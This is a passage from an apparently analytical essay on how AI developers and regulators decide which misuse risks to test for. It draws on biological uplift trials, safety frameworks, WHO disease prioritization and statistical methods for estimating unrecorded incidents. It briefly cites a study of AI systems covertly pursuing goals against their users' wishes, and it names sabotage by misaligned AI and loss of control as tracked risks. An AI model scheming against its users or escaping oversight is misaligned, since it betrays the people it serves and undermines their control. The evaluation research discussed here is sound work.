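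The calculation assumes a constant rate, but better models will probably make it rise. If the rate doubles every year, three years without an event still limit the expected total over those years to about three events, but most of that total falls in the third year. The upper bounds for the three years are about 0.4, 0.9 and 1.7. If the doubling continues, the bound for the fourth year is 3.4, compared with 1 under a constant rate. Growth in the number of users also raises the rate, even if the models stay the same.

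Cases of misuse may also not be independent. If one criminal works out a method and shares it on a forum, dozens of others may use it within weeks. Long periods without any cases are then more likely than the formula implies, and the first recorded case may come at about the same time as many others.

A defender of reactive prioritization could reply that the record is much longer than four years. Terrorists could have tried biological weapons long before chatbots existed, and Anthropic acknowledges that chemical and biological attacks have been rare and have caused limited casualties. This is evidence that such attacks are difficult or unattractive. It is weaker evidence about the future if a lack of expertise held attackers back, because AI might supply that expertise.

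The calculation has another limitation, which counts against the anticipatory view. It gives the same bound for every unrecorded harm, including absurd ones. Evaluators can invent such harms faster than they can test for them, so they still need some way to choose which ones to test.

### How developers choose what to track

Most large AI developers have published safety frameworks that describe which capabilities they watch for and what they will do if a model acquires them. According to Zhang, nearly all of these frameworks set triggers for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which tests the company's models for dangerous capabilities, found that every framework from a leading developer mentioned biological risk. The team called this "striking", since language models are general-purpose and could contribute to many other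 threats.

| Framework | Capabilities tracked | Basis for choosing them |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 version | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI self-improvement | Five criteria that a capability must meet |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 version | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; AI research; misalignment | Plausible routes to severe harm, and the lowest level of capability that would matter |
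| Anthropic, July 2026 version | Known chemical and biological weapons; novel ones; sabotage by misaligned AI; automated research | Expected damage, AI's contribution, historical comparison and lack of early warning |

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has the most explicit test for choosing which capabilities to evaluate. The harm must be plausible and severe, which for OpenAI means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It must be "net new", meaning that people could not already cause it at the same scale or cost with older tools. It must be immediate or impossible to remedy, which is the main argument for not waiting for a first case. Finally, evaluators must be able to measure the capability. This last requirement is practical, but it reintroduces one of the biases that Casper and colleagues complain about by excluding severe dangers that nobody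 knows how to test for.

According to Shah and colleagues, threat modellers at Google DeepMind start by looking for the most plausible ways someone could use a model to cause severe harm, and estimate the damage from each. They prioritize risks for which they can foresee how the necessary capability would arise, and leave more speculative ones to later research. Google is the only one of the three to track harmful manipulation, meaning a model's ability to change people's beliefs and behaviour on a scale that could cause severe harm.

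Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires the company to publish its criteria for choosing threat models, and its February risk report lists them. Anthropic looks for threats that are both likely and highly damaging, and where AI clearly adds something beyond existing technologies. It gives lower priority to attacks that have historically been rare or less damaging, unless it has specific reasons to expect AI to change the pattern. It gives more weight to threats that come with little early warning, because prevention matters more when there is little time to respond.

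These criteria explain some narrow choices. Anthropic has set aside radiological and nuclear weapons in its risk report because it believes that lack of access to materials limits attackers more than lack of knowledge does. It ranks chemical weapons below biological ones partly because an attacker would probably need many smaller chemical attacks to reach a catastrophic death toll, and the authorities could detect some of the early ones. In effect, Anthropic relies more on observing misuse, and less on anticipating it, where it expects warning signs.

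Cyberattacks seem to fit this pattern too. Anthropic's policy has no separate threshold for them, although its threat intelligence staff monitor how criminals use its models in cyberattacks. Yet a framework that Anthropic proposed for legislation includes offensive cyber operations among its four priority risks. OpenAI and Google both track cyberattacks. Developers with similar models and information have therefore listed different risks, which suggests that the criteria leave a lot to judgement.

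The lists can also change without any new misuse. In May 2026 Anthropic revised its threshold for novel weapons to "better track the threat model of concern", according to the policy's version history (Anthropic, 2026). Evaluators who work from observed cases have to revise the list when the cases change, whereas those who work from threat models revise it when the experts change their minds. Outsiders may find it hard to judge whether the experts had good reason to.

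### From a threat model to a test

A threat model is too broad to test directly. Gekker and colleagues narrow it to a risk scenario by specifying such things as the target and the period. A government that has no nuclear plants, for instance, can drop any scenario about attacking one. For biological weapons, the whole chain from actor to threshold might look like this, at a very general level:

1. **Actor.** A few people with basic scientific training and modest funds want to kill a large number of people.
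2. **Route to harm.** They try to obtain a known biological agent and use it as a weapon.
3. **Where AI could help.** They lack an expert who could plan the work and tell them what they have got wrong.
4. **Required capability.** The model gives them much better guidance than they could find on the internet.
5. **Threshold.** With the model, people like them produce plans that are better by a chosen factor.

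Zhang argues that evaluators often leave the actor vague, and proposes that they specify six things before testing: technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Musheno explains that these details matter because the same help from AI may be all that a trained biologist with a laboratory still needs to cause harm, yet leave an amateur far from able to do so. He recommends that evaluators also report which obstacles remain after the model has helped.

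Anthropic tested roughly this threat model in an uplift trial. Participants had two days to write a comprehensive plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group could use the internet, and the other group could also use a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric. Anthropic set the threshold for stronger safeguards at 2.8 times the control group's score.

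A cheaper test than the uplift trial could have led to a different conclusion about Claude Sonnet 3.7. The model scored 39.7% on a multiple-choice virology test that includes images, while human experts scored 22.1%. But in the uplift trial it improved people's plans by a factor of only 1.53, and Anthropic left it under its basic protections.

The trial still falls well short of a real attack. Anthropic says it cannot easily convert the results into a level of risk because it doesn't know how skilled real attackers would be, experts disagree about how much hands-on experience matters, and evaluators have to test safer substitutes for the dangerous tasks. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, tries to make that conversion by combining capability results with historical cases, expert estimates and the frequency of comparable events.

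### Biological safeguards before any published case

In May 2025 Anthropic added stronger protections to a new model, Claude Opus 4, because of the danger of biological weapons. It had not published any case of someone misusing its models for that purpose. *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models misused to develop biological weapons* (Zimmermann, 2026) reports that in September 2026, when Anthropic described blocked research that could have led to such weapons, it said no company had yet publicly shared evidence of this kind of misuse. Evaluators who waited for a published case would have started at least 16 months later.

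The decision rested on test results that were not clear-cut. The control group's plans scored 25%, while those of participants using Opus 4 scored 63%. That uplift of 2.53 was below the threshold of 2.8, and every participant's plan still contained critical failures. Biosecurity specialists from Deloitte questioned the model over three days and found that it substantially increased the risk in parts of the process but made errors that would stop many real attackers.

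Anthropic concluded that it was "no longer comfortable ruling out" the need for stronger safeguards. This was reasonable because the trial's score of 63% had a margin of error of 13 points either way. The true score could have been as high as 76%, and 70% would have reached the threshold. Anthropic judged that basic protections were enough for the smaller Claude Sonnet 4, which scored 42%, an uplift of 1.70. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), in force at the time, committed the company not to deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable.

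The main safeguards are classifiers that read requests and answers in real time and block information an attacker would need. Anthropic pays outsiders up to $45,000 for finding a general way past them, and it secures the model's weights more tightly against theft. Legitimate users, including biologists, need an exemption if the classifiers would block their work, and Anthropic vets them manually before granting one. The classifiers were off for 133 million exchanges with contractors until April 2026, according to *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026).

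Acting early does not prove that the danger was real, and later experiments have had mixed results. Musheno cites a study in which non-experts with a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable laboratory protocol as people with only the internet. But when 153 people did laboratory work, using mid-2025 models had no significant effect on whether they completed the series of steps. Tests based on written plans may therefore overstate how much those models could help an amateur. The result is weaker evidence about the much stronger models of December 2026.

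Critics can also object to the standard of proof. Zhang quotes David Krueger, one of Casper's co-authors, who told Canadian legislators that current tests can show a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". If so, a developer that adds safeguards whenever it cannot rule out a danger will end up adding them to every new model, whatever the tests find. Something like this has happened at Anthropic, which has required the stronger protections for every model whose general capabilities are similar to or greater than Opus 4's. It now reserves the expensive uplift trials for weaker models, where the result could still change the decision.

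This seems a reasonable trade-off for blocking a narrow set of biological requests, but it would be much harder to defend for a safeguard that kept a useful model off the market. Anthropic has since loosened its commitment. Its 2026 policy separates what the company will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do, on the grounds that a developer that pauses alone may leave the lead to less careful rivals.

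Anthropic already treats several of its models as able to give people with a basic technical background significant help with known weapons, according to *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026), an outside assessment. Anthropic's evaluators now ask whether a model can replace or greatly speed up expert researchers who want to develop new weapons. The reviewers urge the company to develop new tests of this ability with outside groups, run more trials with human participants and commission independent risk assessments.

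## The case for combining the two by rule

Evaluators who rely only on observed misuse may not test for a catastrophe until after it has happened. If they rely only on threat models, they have trouble telling a neglected danger from an imaginary one. Supporters of a combined rule therefore want evaluators to use threat models to set a minimum amount of testing for severe harms that nobody has seen, and to keep that minimum even when the only reason to cut it is that no such harm has been recorded. Evaluators would then use observed misuse to decide what else to test and to correct the threat models.

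Suppose a team has 100 days of expert time each quarter. It might reserve 30 days for severe harms that haven't been observed and use the other 70 for whatever abuse its investigators are finding. If fraud surges, the team can move all 70 days to fraud, but none of the 30. It would also write down in advance what would change the split, such as a near miss. Most evaluators already draw on both kinds of evidence, but this position also requires them to commit to such rules in advance.

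### Versions in policy and guidance

Goldstein and Sastry advise policymakers not to focus on plausibility, performance or observed use alone, because some uncertainty remains at every stage. They also suggest that governments could require and run a small number of tests while companies oversee more tests of lower risk. This would protect some tests from commercial pressure, though they don't say how large the government's share should be.

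The most detailed official version is the safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Developers of the most capable models can show that they comply with the EU AI Act by signing the Code or by other means. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the rules took effect in August 2025, with enforcement to follow a year later.

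Signatories must always include four specified risks in their list, even if nobody has observed them: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control of a model; and harmful manipulation. The research organisation METR lists the same four in an example framework based on a late draft of the Code. Signatories must also look for further risks by considering incidents and near misses, what they learn from monitoring their own models after release, and information about similar models.

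For each risk on the list, the companies write scenarios, test the model and keep monitoring it after release. If monitoring or a serious incident reveals a problem, they assess the risk more broadly or deeply. They review their whole safety framework at least every 12 months, and sooner if incidents or near misses suggest that a model's risks are unacceptable. An incident with another company's similar model can be enough to require an early review.

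The Code's specified risks work much like the minimum in the combined rule, but observed misuse has a narrower role. Signatories look only for "systemic" risks, so a developer could see a lot of ordinary fraud and decide that the Code does not require it to test for fraud. Mengesha and colleagues also point out that the Code requires signatories to collect and analyse monitoring data but does not specify how to analyse it. Two developers could therefore see the same rise in abuse and reach different conclusions about whether to test more.

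The US standards agency NIST takes a similar approach in its draft guidance *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, first published in 2024. It advises developers to anticipate misuse and measure the risk before release, then collect evidence of misuse and respond to it afterwards.

### How the World Health Organization ranks diseases

The World Health Organization (WHO) has faced a comparable problem for longer. Thousands of known viruses and bacteria can infect people, but only a few have caused large epidemics, and researchers cannot develop vaccines and drugs for all of them. Since 2015, WHO has kept a list of diseases that could cause a public health emergency and have few or no effective treatments or vaccines.

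Si Mehand, Al-Shorbaji and colleagues (2018), in *The WHO R&D Blueprint*, describe how experts revised the list in 2018. WHO asked more than 90 experts to propose two additional diseases each, and then to pick up to five from everyone's proposals. A committee compared the shortlisted diseases on seven criteria. Spread between people counted for about 24% of the score and severity for about 16%. The remaining criteria were:

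- public health conditions in the affected area
- likely effects on society
- the pathogen's potential to evolve
- contact between people and animals
- a mixed group of factors, including links to biological weapons programmes

The experts disagreed so much that the score ranges for many diseases overlapped, and the committee could not rank them. Four diseases scored clearly lower than the rest, but after discussion the committee kept one of them, Rift Valley fever, on the list. AI evaluators who score threats this way will probably find some weak candidates and a lot of disagreement, but not a reliable ranking.

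WHO had found a more serious problem in 2017. Si Mehand, Millett and colleagues (2018), in *World Health Organization Methodology to Prioritize Emerging Infectious Diseases*, report that the diseases with the most support in that year's ranking had all caused major outbreaks recently. WHO tested the ranking by changing the weights, and even doubling the heaviest ones made little difference, but this test cannot correct a bias that most of the experts share. Si Mehand and colleagues recommend reviewing every candidate regardless of recent events, and perhaps adjusting the scores to count against recent emergencies.

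AI experts could easily have the same bias. If they write their threat models soon after a famous cyberattack, they may spend the time reserved for unseen harms on variations of that attack.

### Disease X and the move to families

The 2018 list had seven entries for known diseases and an eighth called Disease X. Disease X stood for a serious international epidemic caused by a pathogen not yet known to make people ill, or by a known pathogen that had become more severe or more contagious. WHO included it so that researchers would do some work that would be useful whatever the disease turned out to be, not to predict the next epidemic.

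The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI) divided its investments along these lines, as *Developing vaccines against epidemic-prone emerging infectious diseases* explains. It funded vaccines against specific pathogens, such as the Lassa and Nipah viruses, and general vaccine technologies that developers could quickly adapt to a new pathogen.

Christofferson and Cormier (2022), in *Beyond the Unknown*, argue that planning around Disease X is too narrow and ignores many threats from known, often neglected diseases. They propose planning instead around traits that groups of pathogens share and the many variables that affect an outbreak. A minimum for unseen AI misuse could have the same drawback if it took specialists away from known abuse that already gets too little attention.

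At the 2018 meeting, the committee also tried to list specific diseases instead of families of pathogens, according to WHO's *2018 Annual review of diseases prioritized under the Research and Development Blueprint* (2018). The previous list had a broad entry for dangerous coronaviruses. The only coronavirus diseases on the new list were MERS and SARS, and the committee put other dangerous coronaviruses on a list of diseases to watch.

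Less than two years later, a new coronavirus related to the SARS virus caused COVID-19. No vaccine for any human coronavirus was available at the time, according to the virologist Malik Peiris in Scientific American's *These Pathogens Could Spark the Next Pandemic, Scientists Warn*. The narrower wording shows how a list of names can leave out a close relative of something on it. It probably did little harm in this case, because the broad entry had not led to a vaccine either and Disease X covered new viruses.

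WHO changed its approach in *Pathogens prioritization* (2024) and assessed whole families of pathogens. More than 200 scientists reviewed 1,652 pathogens in 28 families of viruses and one group of bacteria. They rated each pathogen's risk from 1 to 5, or answered that they had too little data to judge. WHO explains the change by comparing a focus on well-studied pathogens to looking for lost keys under a street lamp because the light is better there. The next pandemic may come from a pathogen that has been studied less.

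WHO now recommends some research on every pathogen family, including those with little apparent pandemic potential. It still lists priority pathogens, which evidence suggests could cause an emergency, but it has added prototype pathogens, which researchers study as models for their relatives. Developing a vaccine for a prototype should help scientists make one for a related virus sooner.

One prototype cannot always represent a whole group of pathogens. WHO chose four for the flaviviruses, the family that includes dengue and Zika, partly because some of these viruses spread through ticks and others through different kinds of mosquito. It chose none for bacteria because it considered each priority bacterium too distinctive to represent others.

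### What AI evaluators could copy

| WHO's category | A possible equivalent in AI testing |
|---|---|
| Priority pathogen | A severe misuse with a detailed threat model, such as amateurs making a known biological weapon |
| Pathogen family | A group of misuses that depend on the same skill, such as finding unknown flaws in software |
| Prototype pathogen | A task that stands in for others in its group, such as fixing a harmless laboratory procedure that has gone wrong |
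| Disease X | Open-ended red-teaming, plus experts and testing tools that evaluators can quickly redirect to a new threat |

The equivalent of Disease X is probably the most useful of these. A team can't write a test for a misuse that nobody has thought of, but it can prepare to write one quickly once the misuse is known. It could recruit specialists in advance, agree on how to handle dangerous results, and build software that runs new tasks on any model.

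Families and prototypes are harder to apply to AI misuse. Viruses in a family have a common ancestor, so they often share structures that a drug or vaccine can target. Misuses have no common ancestor, and people can group them by skill, by target or by attacker. Skills that look related may develop separately. In Google DeepMind's cyber tests, the same model was far better at avoiding detection than at exploiting vulnerabilities. If AI misuse is more like WHO's bacteria than its viruses, results on one task will do little to predict results on others, and evaluators will need many more tests.

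The results also don't last as long, because a capability test applies to only one model and evaluators have to repeat it for the next, while a vaccine for a prototype may be useful for decades. WHO took from late 2022 to mid-2024 to complete the latest revision of its list, and AI developers can release several generations of models in that time. A third difference is that criminals, unlike viruses, can read evaluators' plans and choose something that nobody is testing. Evaluators might therefore publish the size of the minimum and keep some tests secret.

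### What a test is worth

Evaluators can compare a test for common misuse with a test for an unseen disaster by estimating what each is worth:

*Value of a test = chance that its result changes a decision × expected loss averted by that change − cost of the test*

A test that cannot change any decision has no value under this rule, even if the danger is enormous. Anthropic followed similar reasoning when it stopped running expensive uplift trials on models that would get the stronger protections anyway. Evaluators should also subtract the harm a safeguard causes from the loss it averts. For example, a safeguard that stops a fraud may also block thousands of honest customers.

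In an invented example, fraud costs $200 million a year. A test has a 10% chance of changing a decision, and the new decision would avert 20% of the loss. Before testing costs, the test is worth 10% × 20% × $200 million, or $4 million.

The other test is for an event that nobody has seen and that would cost $500 billion. If the chance of the event is 1 in 1,000 each year, the expected loss is $500 million a year. This test has only a 5% chance of changing a decision, and a changed decision would again avert 20% of the loss, so the test is worth $5 million, slightly more than the fraud test. But because the event has never happened, reasonable estimates of its yearly chance might range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100.

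| Test | Expected loss per year | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud | $200 million | $4 million |
| Unseen event, chance of 1 in 10,000 | $50 million | $0.5 million |
| Unseen event, chance of 1 in 1,000 | $500 million | $5 million |
| Unseen event, chance of 1 in 100 | $5 billion | $50 million |

The ranking therefore depends on a number that evaluators cannot get from telemetry. The two tests are equally valuable if the event has a 1 in 1,250 chance of happening each year. By the calculation for empty records, evaluators would need 3,750 years of perfect detection without a case to show with 95% confidence that the chance was lower. A provider can learn a good deal from its traffic about who is attempting fraud, and something about whether anyone is asking for help with a weapon, but it would take far too long to learn how often someone succeeds.

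Evaluators might average the estimates to get around this. If they consider the three chances equally likely, the test for the unseen event is worth $18.5 million on average, over four times as much as the fraud test. But nearly all of that comes from the highest estimate. Even if they gave the 1 in 100 figure only a 10% probability, it would still contribute $5 million. Anyone who can persuade evaluators to give a high estimate even a small probability can therefore push a test to the top of the list. This is a good reason not to allocate the whole budget by formula.

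The formula can also favor splitting tests between risks, because evaluators usually learn less from a second test of the same risk than from the first. Suppose each further test is worth half as much as the one before, and the unseen event has a chance of 1 in 1,000. Successive tests for the event are then worth $5 million, $2.5 million and $1.25 million, and successive tests for fraud are worth $4 million, $2 million and $1 million. A team that can run four tests should run two of each.

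Costs can also change the order. In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), experts ranked ways to improve AI security by importance and by cost-effectiveness. A national strategy to deter attacks on AI systems came first for importance, while an online collection of security tools and guidance came first for cost-effectiveness. These were projects rather than capability tests, but evaluators who rank threats only by severity could still overlook cheap tests.

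### How large the minimum should be

The main objection to a reserved minimum is that people who disagreed about whether to test for an unseen catastrophe will now disagree about whether to reserve 5% of the effort or 50%. The EU Code doesn't settle this either. It requires signatories to examine the specified risks with proportionate scrutiny, but they can still disagree about how large the risks are.

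The objection is largely right, since nobody can calculate the correct share without the missing probability. But it is easier to agree on the size of the share than on the probability. In the example, a test for the unseen event is worth $0.5 million even on the lowest estimate. If it costs $200,000, people have a reason to run it whether they think the chance is 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100. They disagree only about how many more tests to run, so the minimum could start with the tests that are worth their cost on every serious estimate.

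A critic could answer that specialists are scarcer than money, and that each test takes time they could have spent on other work. This is a fair point about security experts, who could test for either ransomware or an attack on a power grid. It is weaker for biologists, because a virologist who stops testing for biological weapons is unlikely to be much help against romance scams.

A team can also agree on the share before it knows which cases will be in next year's news. WHO's experience suggests that experts give too much weight to recent outbreaks, and managers who have just dealt with a public scandal may well give it too much weight too. Requiring a written justification for any reduction will make it harder for managers to gradually abandon the tests for unseen harms during busy quarters.

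The share should still respond to evidence. Reasons to raise it include a near miss, a model that crosses a danger threshold or an alarm from an early-warning system. Reasons to lower it include better defences or evidence that the tests no longer change any decisions. A year without an incident should hardly affect it, because an event with a 1 in 100 chance of happening each year has a 99% chance of not happening in any given year.

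Whoever sets the share may also profit from it. Gekker works at Irregular (formerly Pattern Labs), which sells red-teaming and helped design the ranking of security priorities. Standards for top-level red-teaming came second in that ranking for cost-effectiveness. Gekker and colleagues disclosed this interest under the rules of RAND, a research organisation that employs several of them, and RAND had independent reviewers check the work. Similar checks would be sensible for anyone setting a minimum. Developers have the opposite incentive, since a smaller minimum means cheaper testing and probably an earlier release.

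## How much misuse goes unrecorded, and whether the gap can be corrected

An evaluator who chooses tests from observed misuse needs a record that is either nearly complete or wrong in a known way. If a provider catches one in ten abusers of every kind, its record misses 90% of the abuse but still ranks fraud above malware if fraud is more common. But if the provider catches half of its fraudsters and only one in 500 of the people asking about poisons, the record overstates fraud relative to poisons, and an evaluator who doesn't know those two rates can't correct for it.

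The record of AI misuse is plainly incomplete, so the dispute is about whether anyone can correct for the missing cases. Supporters of reactive prioritization can point to epidemiologists, who routinely estimate the true number of cases of a disease from partial counts. Critics can answer that sick people, unlike people who misuse AI, don't usually try to avoid detection.

### Why a rising count is hard to read

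The number of cases in a record is the product of four things:

*Recorded cases = true rate × exposure × chance of detection × chance of reporting*

The true rate is the number of cases of misuse per unit of use, and exposure is the amount of use. Detection means that somebody notices a case. Reporting means that a detected case enters the record the evaluator reads.

In a hypothetical example, people misuse a chatbot in 5 of every million conversations. The provider detects a fifth of these cases and publishes a tenth of the ones it detects. Doubling the number of conversations or any one of these three rates doubles the published count.

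| What changed | Misuses per million conversations | Conversations | Detected | Reported | Recorded cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 5 | 100 million | 20% | 10% | 10 |
| Abuse became more common | 10 | 100 million | 20% | 10% | 20 |
| The service grew | 5 | 200 million | 20% | 10% | 20 |
| Classifiers improved | 5 | 100 million | 40% | 10% | 20 |
| The provider published more | 5 | 100 million | 20% | 20% | 20 |

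Growth in the service means more victims, so it may justify more testing even though each conversation is no more dangerous than before. A rise in recorded misuse that comes from better classifiers or fuller publication is no reason to think that anything has got worse. Changes can also cancel out. If abuse doubles while abusers' evasion halves the share that is detected, the count stays the same.

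Mengesha and colleagues divide detection and reporting for public databases into six steps. The harm has to be detectable, someone has to recognise that AI played a part, and someone has to make a record that survives. The record then has to reach a person who reports it, the database has to pick up the report, and the report has to fit the database's definition of an incident. If 70% of the cases that reached each step passed it, fewer than 12% would pass all six. A chatbot's shocking answer to an American user passes easily. Incidents related to terrorism pass less easily, Mengesha and colleagues note, because authorities may suppress them for national security reasons.

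Databases also differ in what they count as one case. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of failures and attacks involving AI agents, records a malware campaign once, however many victims it had. One independent research site supplied the largest block of its records, and companies with mature disclosure programmes are more visible than others. Its counts therefore "track who publishes", in the words of the registry's paper, and do not estimate how common anything is. News-based databases are also skewed toward large companies, according to *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), an analysis of 1,901 incidents.

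Providers see more than journalists do, but they too depend partly on reports from people. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of faults in generative AI cloud services, in which people reported 38.3% of the incidents and automated monitors caught the rest. Providers should expect to miss a larger share of misuse than of breakdowns, because customers have good reason to report a broken service, while criminals have no reason to report a request that succeeded.

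Researchers can sometimes check whether growing interest in a subject explains a rise in recorded incidents. For *Scheming in the wild* (2026), Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs searched X for transcripts in which AI systems appeared to pursue goals covertly against their users' wishes. Monthly incidents rose 4.9-fold between October 2025 and March 2026, while posts discussing the subject rose only 1.7-fold, so growing interest probably doesn't explain the whole rise. The remaining increase, nearly threefold, could still come from more people using AI agents. The same check would be hard to do for misuse because few criminals post their own transcripts.

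### Multiplying up from reported cases

Epidemiologists often estimate the share of cases that gets through each step towards being recorded, then divide the recorded count by all of those shares. *Estimates of the Prevalence of Pandemic (H1N1) 2009, United States, April–July 2009* (Reed, Angulo and colleagues, 2009) did this for swine flu, using surveys, outbreak investigations and some assumptions to estimate a range for each share. American laboratories had confirmed 43,677 cases by late July 2009. The table applies the middle of each range to 1,000 people who were ill but not in hospital.

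| Step | Range | People left, until 12 May | People left, after 12 May |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sees a doctor | 42–58% | 500 | 500 |
| Doctor takes a specimen | 19–34% | 133 | 133 |
| Specimen goes for confirmatory testing | 20–30%, then 5–15% | 33 | 13 |
| Test detects the virus | 90–100% | 31 | 13 |
| Laboratory result reaches the CDC | 95–100% | 31 | 12 |

In the later period, about 12 of every 1,000 ill people entered the record, so each recorded case represented about 80 ill people. Reed and colleagues drew 10,000 random combinations from the ranges instead of using only the middle values. Their median multiplier for the whole period was 79, with a 90% range of 47 to 148. For patients in hospital, whom doctors tested much more often, the multiplier was 2.7. They estimated that the 43,677 confirmed cases represented 1.8 to 5.7 million cases in total.

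The multiplier for cases outside hospital was 33 until 12 May and 84 afterwards, although the virus had not changed. Public health laboratories were overloaded, so doctors were told in new guidance to concentrate confirmatory testing on hospital patients. If the number of people falling ill had stayed the same, recorded cases outside hospital would have dropped by about 60%. A provider's recorded misuse could easily fall in the same way if a wave of abuse forced its investigators to pursue only the most serious accounts.

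Even the figure of 79 soon went out of date. *A Perspective on Multiple Waves of Influenza Pandemics* uses 700 for the pandemic as a whole, because many doctors stopped testing. Multipliers estimated for one country also apply poorly to others. *Food safety challenges and One Health within Europe* gives 47 true cases of *Campylobacter* infection for each reported one in the EU, and 40,000 in Bulgaria, though with large uncertainties. According to *Serological cross-sectional studies on salmonella incidence in eight European countries*, estimates of salmonella infections from blood tests across Europe did not correlate with the number of cases each country reported.

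These differences can reverse priorities. In *Foodborne Illness Acquired in the United States*, Scallan and colleagues (2011) started from 3,704 laboratory-confirmed cases a year of *E. coli* O157 and 1,295 of *Clostridium perfringens*, another cause of food poisoning. After correction, they estimated that foodborne infections acquired in the country caused 63,000 *E. coli* O157 illnesses and 966,000 *C. perfringens* illnesses each year. *C. perfringens* had about a third as many confirmed cases but an estimated 15 times as many illnesses. Ranking the two by raw counts would have wrongly treated *E. coli* O157 as more common, though it might still deserve more attention because it is much more dangerous to each person who catches it.

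Severe cases are easier to record than mild ones, which helps reactive prioritization somewhat. In Australia, the health system counted about half of severe food poisoning cases but only one in 150 mild ones, according to *Estimating Community Incidence of Salmonella, Campylobacter, and Shiga Toxin–producing Escherichia coli Infections*. If AI misuse follows the same pattern, the record will miss many petty scams but relatively few disasters. However, a disaster becomes conspicuous only after it has happened, and someone quietly preparing one is easier to miss, as mild cases are.

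Surveys of fraud victims offer a crude way to estimate how much AI-enabled fraud goes unreported. Mengesha and colleagues cite surveys in which only 4.8% of victims of mass-market consumer fraud complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau (a US consumer organisation), which implies about 20 victims for each complaint. In 2025, the FBI received about 62,000 complaints about cryptocurrency investment fraud, a type it associates with AI-generated media. Multiplying by 20 would suggest about 1.2 million victims. However, the surveys date from 2005 to 2017, and nobody knows how many of these frauds used AI. Researchers could get a better multiplier by surveying victims again, which wouldn't require the criminals' cooperation.

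### Estimating the missing cases from overlapping lists

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by netting some, marking them, releasing them and netting again. If a quarter of the second catch carries marks, the first catch was probably about a quarter of all the fish. Epidemiologists use this method, called capture-recapture, with two lists of patients, treating anyone on both lists as recaptured.

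Suppose two organisations keep lists of AI misuse incidents. One has 100, the other has 80, and 20 appear on both, so together they hold 160 distinct incidents. The longer list contains 20 of the 80 incidents on the shorter one, or a quarter. If it also contains a quarter of all incidents, there are about 400. A version of the calculation known as Chapman's formula, which corrects for small samples, gives slightly fewer:

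*N = (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1)/(m + 1) − 1 = (101 × 81)/21 − 1 ≈ 389*

Here *n₁* and *n₂* are the lengths of the lists and *m* is the number of incidents they share. About 229 incidents would then be missing from both lists.

The calculation assumes that being on one list doesn't make an incident more likely to be on the other. AI incident databases almost certainly violate this assumption. Mengesha and colleagues think that the two best known, the AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor, draw on substantially overlapping sources. If the editors of both lists read the same news stories, they will both include a widely reported hack and miss an unreported one. This increases the overlap without changing the true number of incidents, which lowers the estimate. With 50 shared incidents instead of 20, the formula gives a total of only 159.

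The same error can occur when the editors work separately, if some incidents are more conspicuous than others. Suppose there are 1,000 incidents, of which 200 are conspicuous and have a 50% chance of entering each list, while the other 800 have a 5% chance. Each list will hold about 140 incidents, and about 52 will appear on both. The formula then gives a total of about 374, little more than a third of the true number. If the 800 had no chance of entering either list, the estimate would be about 200, and nothing in the calculation would show that the other incidents existed.

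Poor matching, by contrast, raises the estimate. The OECD's monitor groups news stories only within a four-day window, so a later article about the same event may become a new entry. When Mengesha and colleagues repeated their search on chatbots and self-harm in the monitor, they found 77 entries for 2025. After removing duplicates and stories about general patterns, they had three individual incidents. In the example of 100 and 80 incidents, an analyst who recognised only 10 of the 20 shared ones would estimate a total of 743.

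A third list helps somewhat, because statisticians can then allow for dependence between pairs of lists. They still have to make an assumption about the cases on no list, and they cannot test it with the data. Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, tested such methods by estimating how many AI agent actions were missing from incomplete computer logs when the true total was known. In the main trial, the 95% interval contained the true number in 269 of 277 usable runs. Theodoro also simulated logs that lost a fifth more records of the actions that the remaining source could not record. The interval then contained the true number only 18.7% of the time and was barely wider than before, so an analyst would have had no warning that it was unreliable.

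Researchers who study other hidden harms also work from incomplete records. *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026) estimates the number of unrecorded incidents and the deaths in them, based on which reporting systems recorded each known incident. An equivalent for AI misuse would need to estimate both incidents and victims, since one entry may cover a single victim or thousands.

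Capture-recapture can still be useful for estimating a minimum number of AI incidents. Shared news sources and differences in how noticeable incidents are both push the estimate down, so if the analyst matches duplicates carefully, the true total is probably higher than the estimate. An evaluator could use this minimum to reject a claim that some kind of misuse is negligible, but not to confirm one.

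### Cases that arrive late

A record usually undercounts its most recent months because some reports have not arrived yet. Epidemiologists correct for this by nowcasting. They learn from older cases how long reports usually take, then scale up the recent counts. If a fifth of incidents normally enter a database within a month, four entries for last month would give an estimate of about 20 incidents.

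Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, corrected for late reports in the AI Incident Database by multiplying the incident counts for the latest months by up to five. Incidents involving self-driving cars took an average of 170 days to appear in the database. Deepfake incidents (those involving realistic fake images, video or audio) came in much faster after 2021, with a median delay of one day and 97.7% arriving within four months.

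Reporting delay is probably the easiest problem to correct, because analysts can check each estimate when the late reports come in. But nowcasting, which estimates how many reports are still to come, misses cases that are never recorded. It also fails when the delay changes, for instance if a provider switches from publishing misuse cases yearly to monthly.

### A test against a mandatory record

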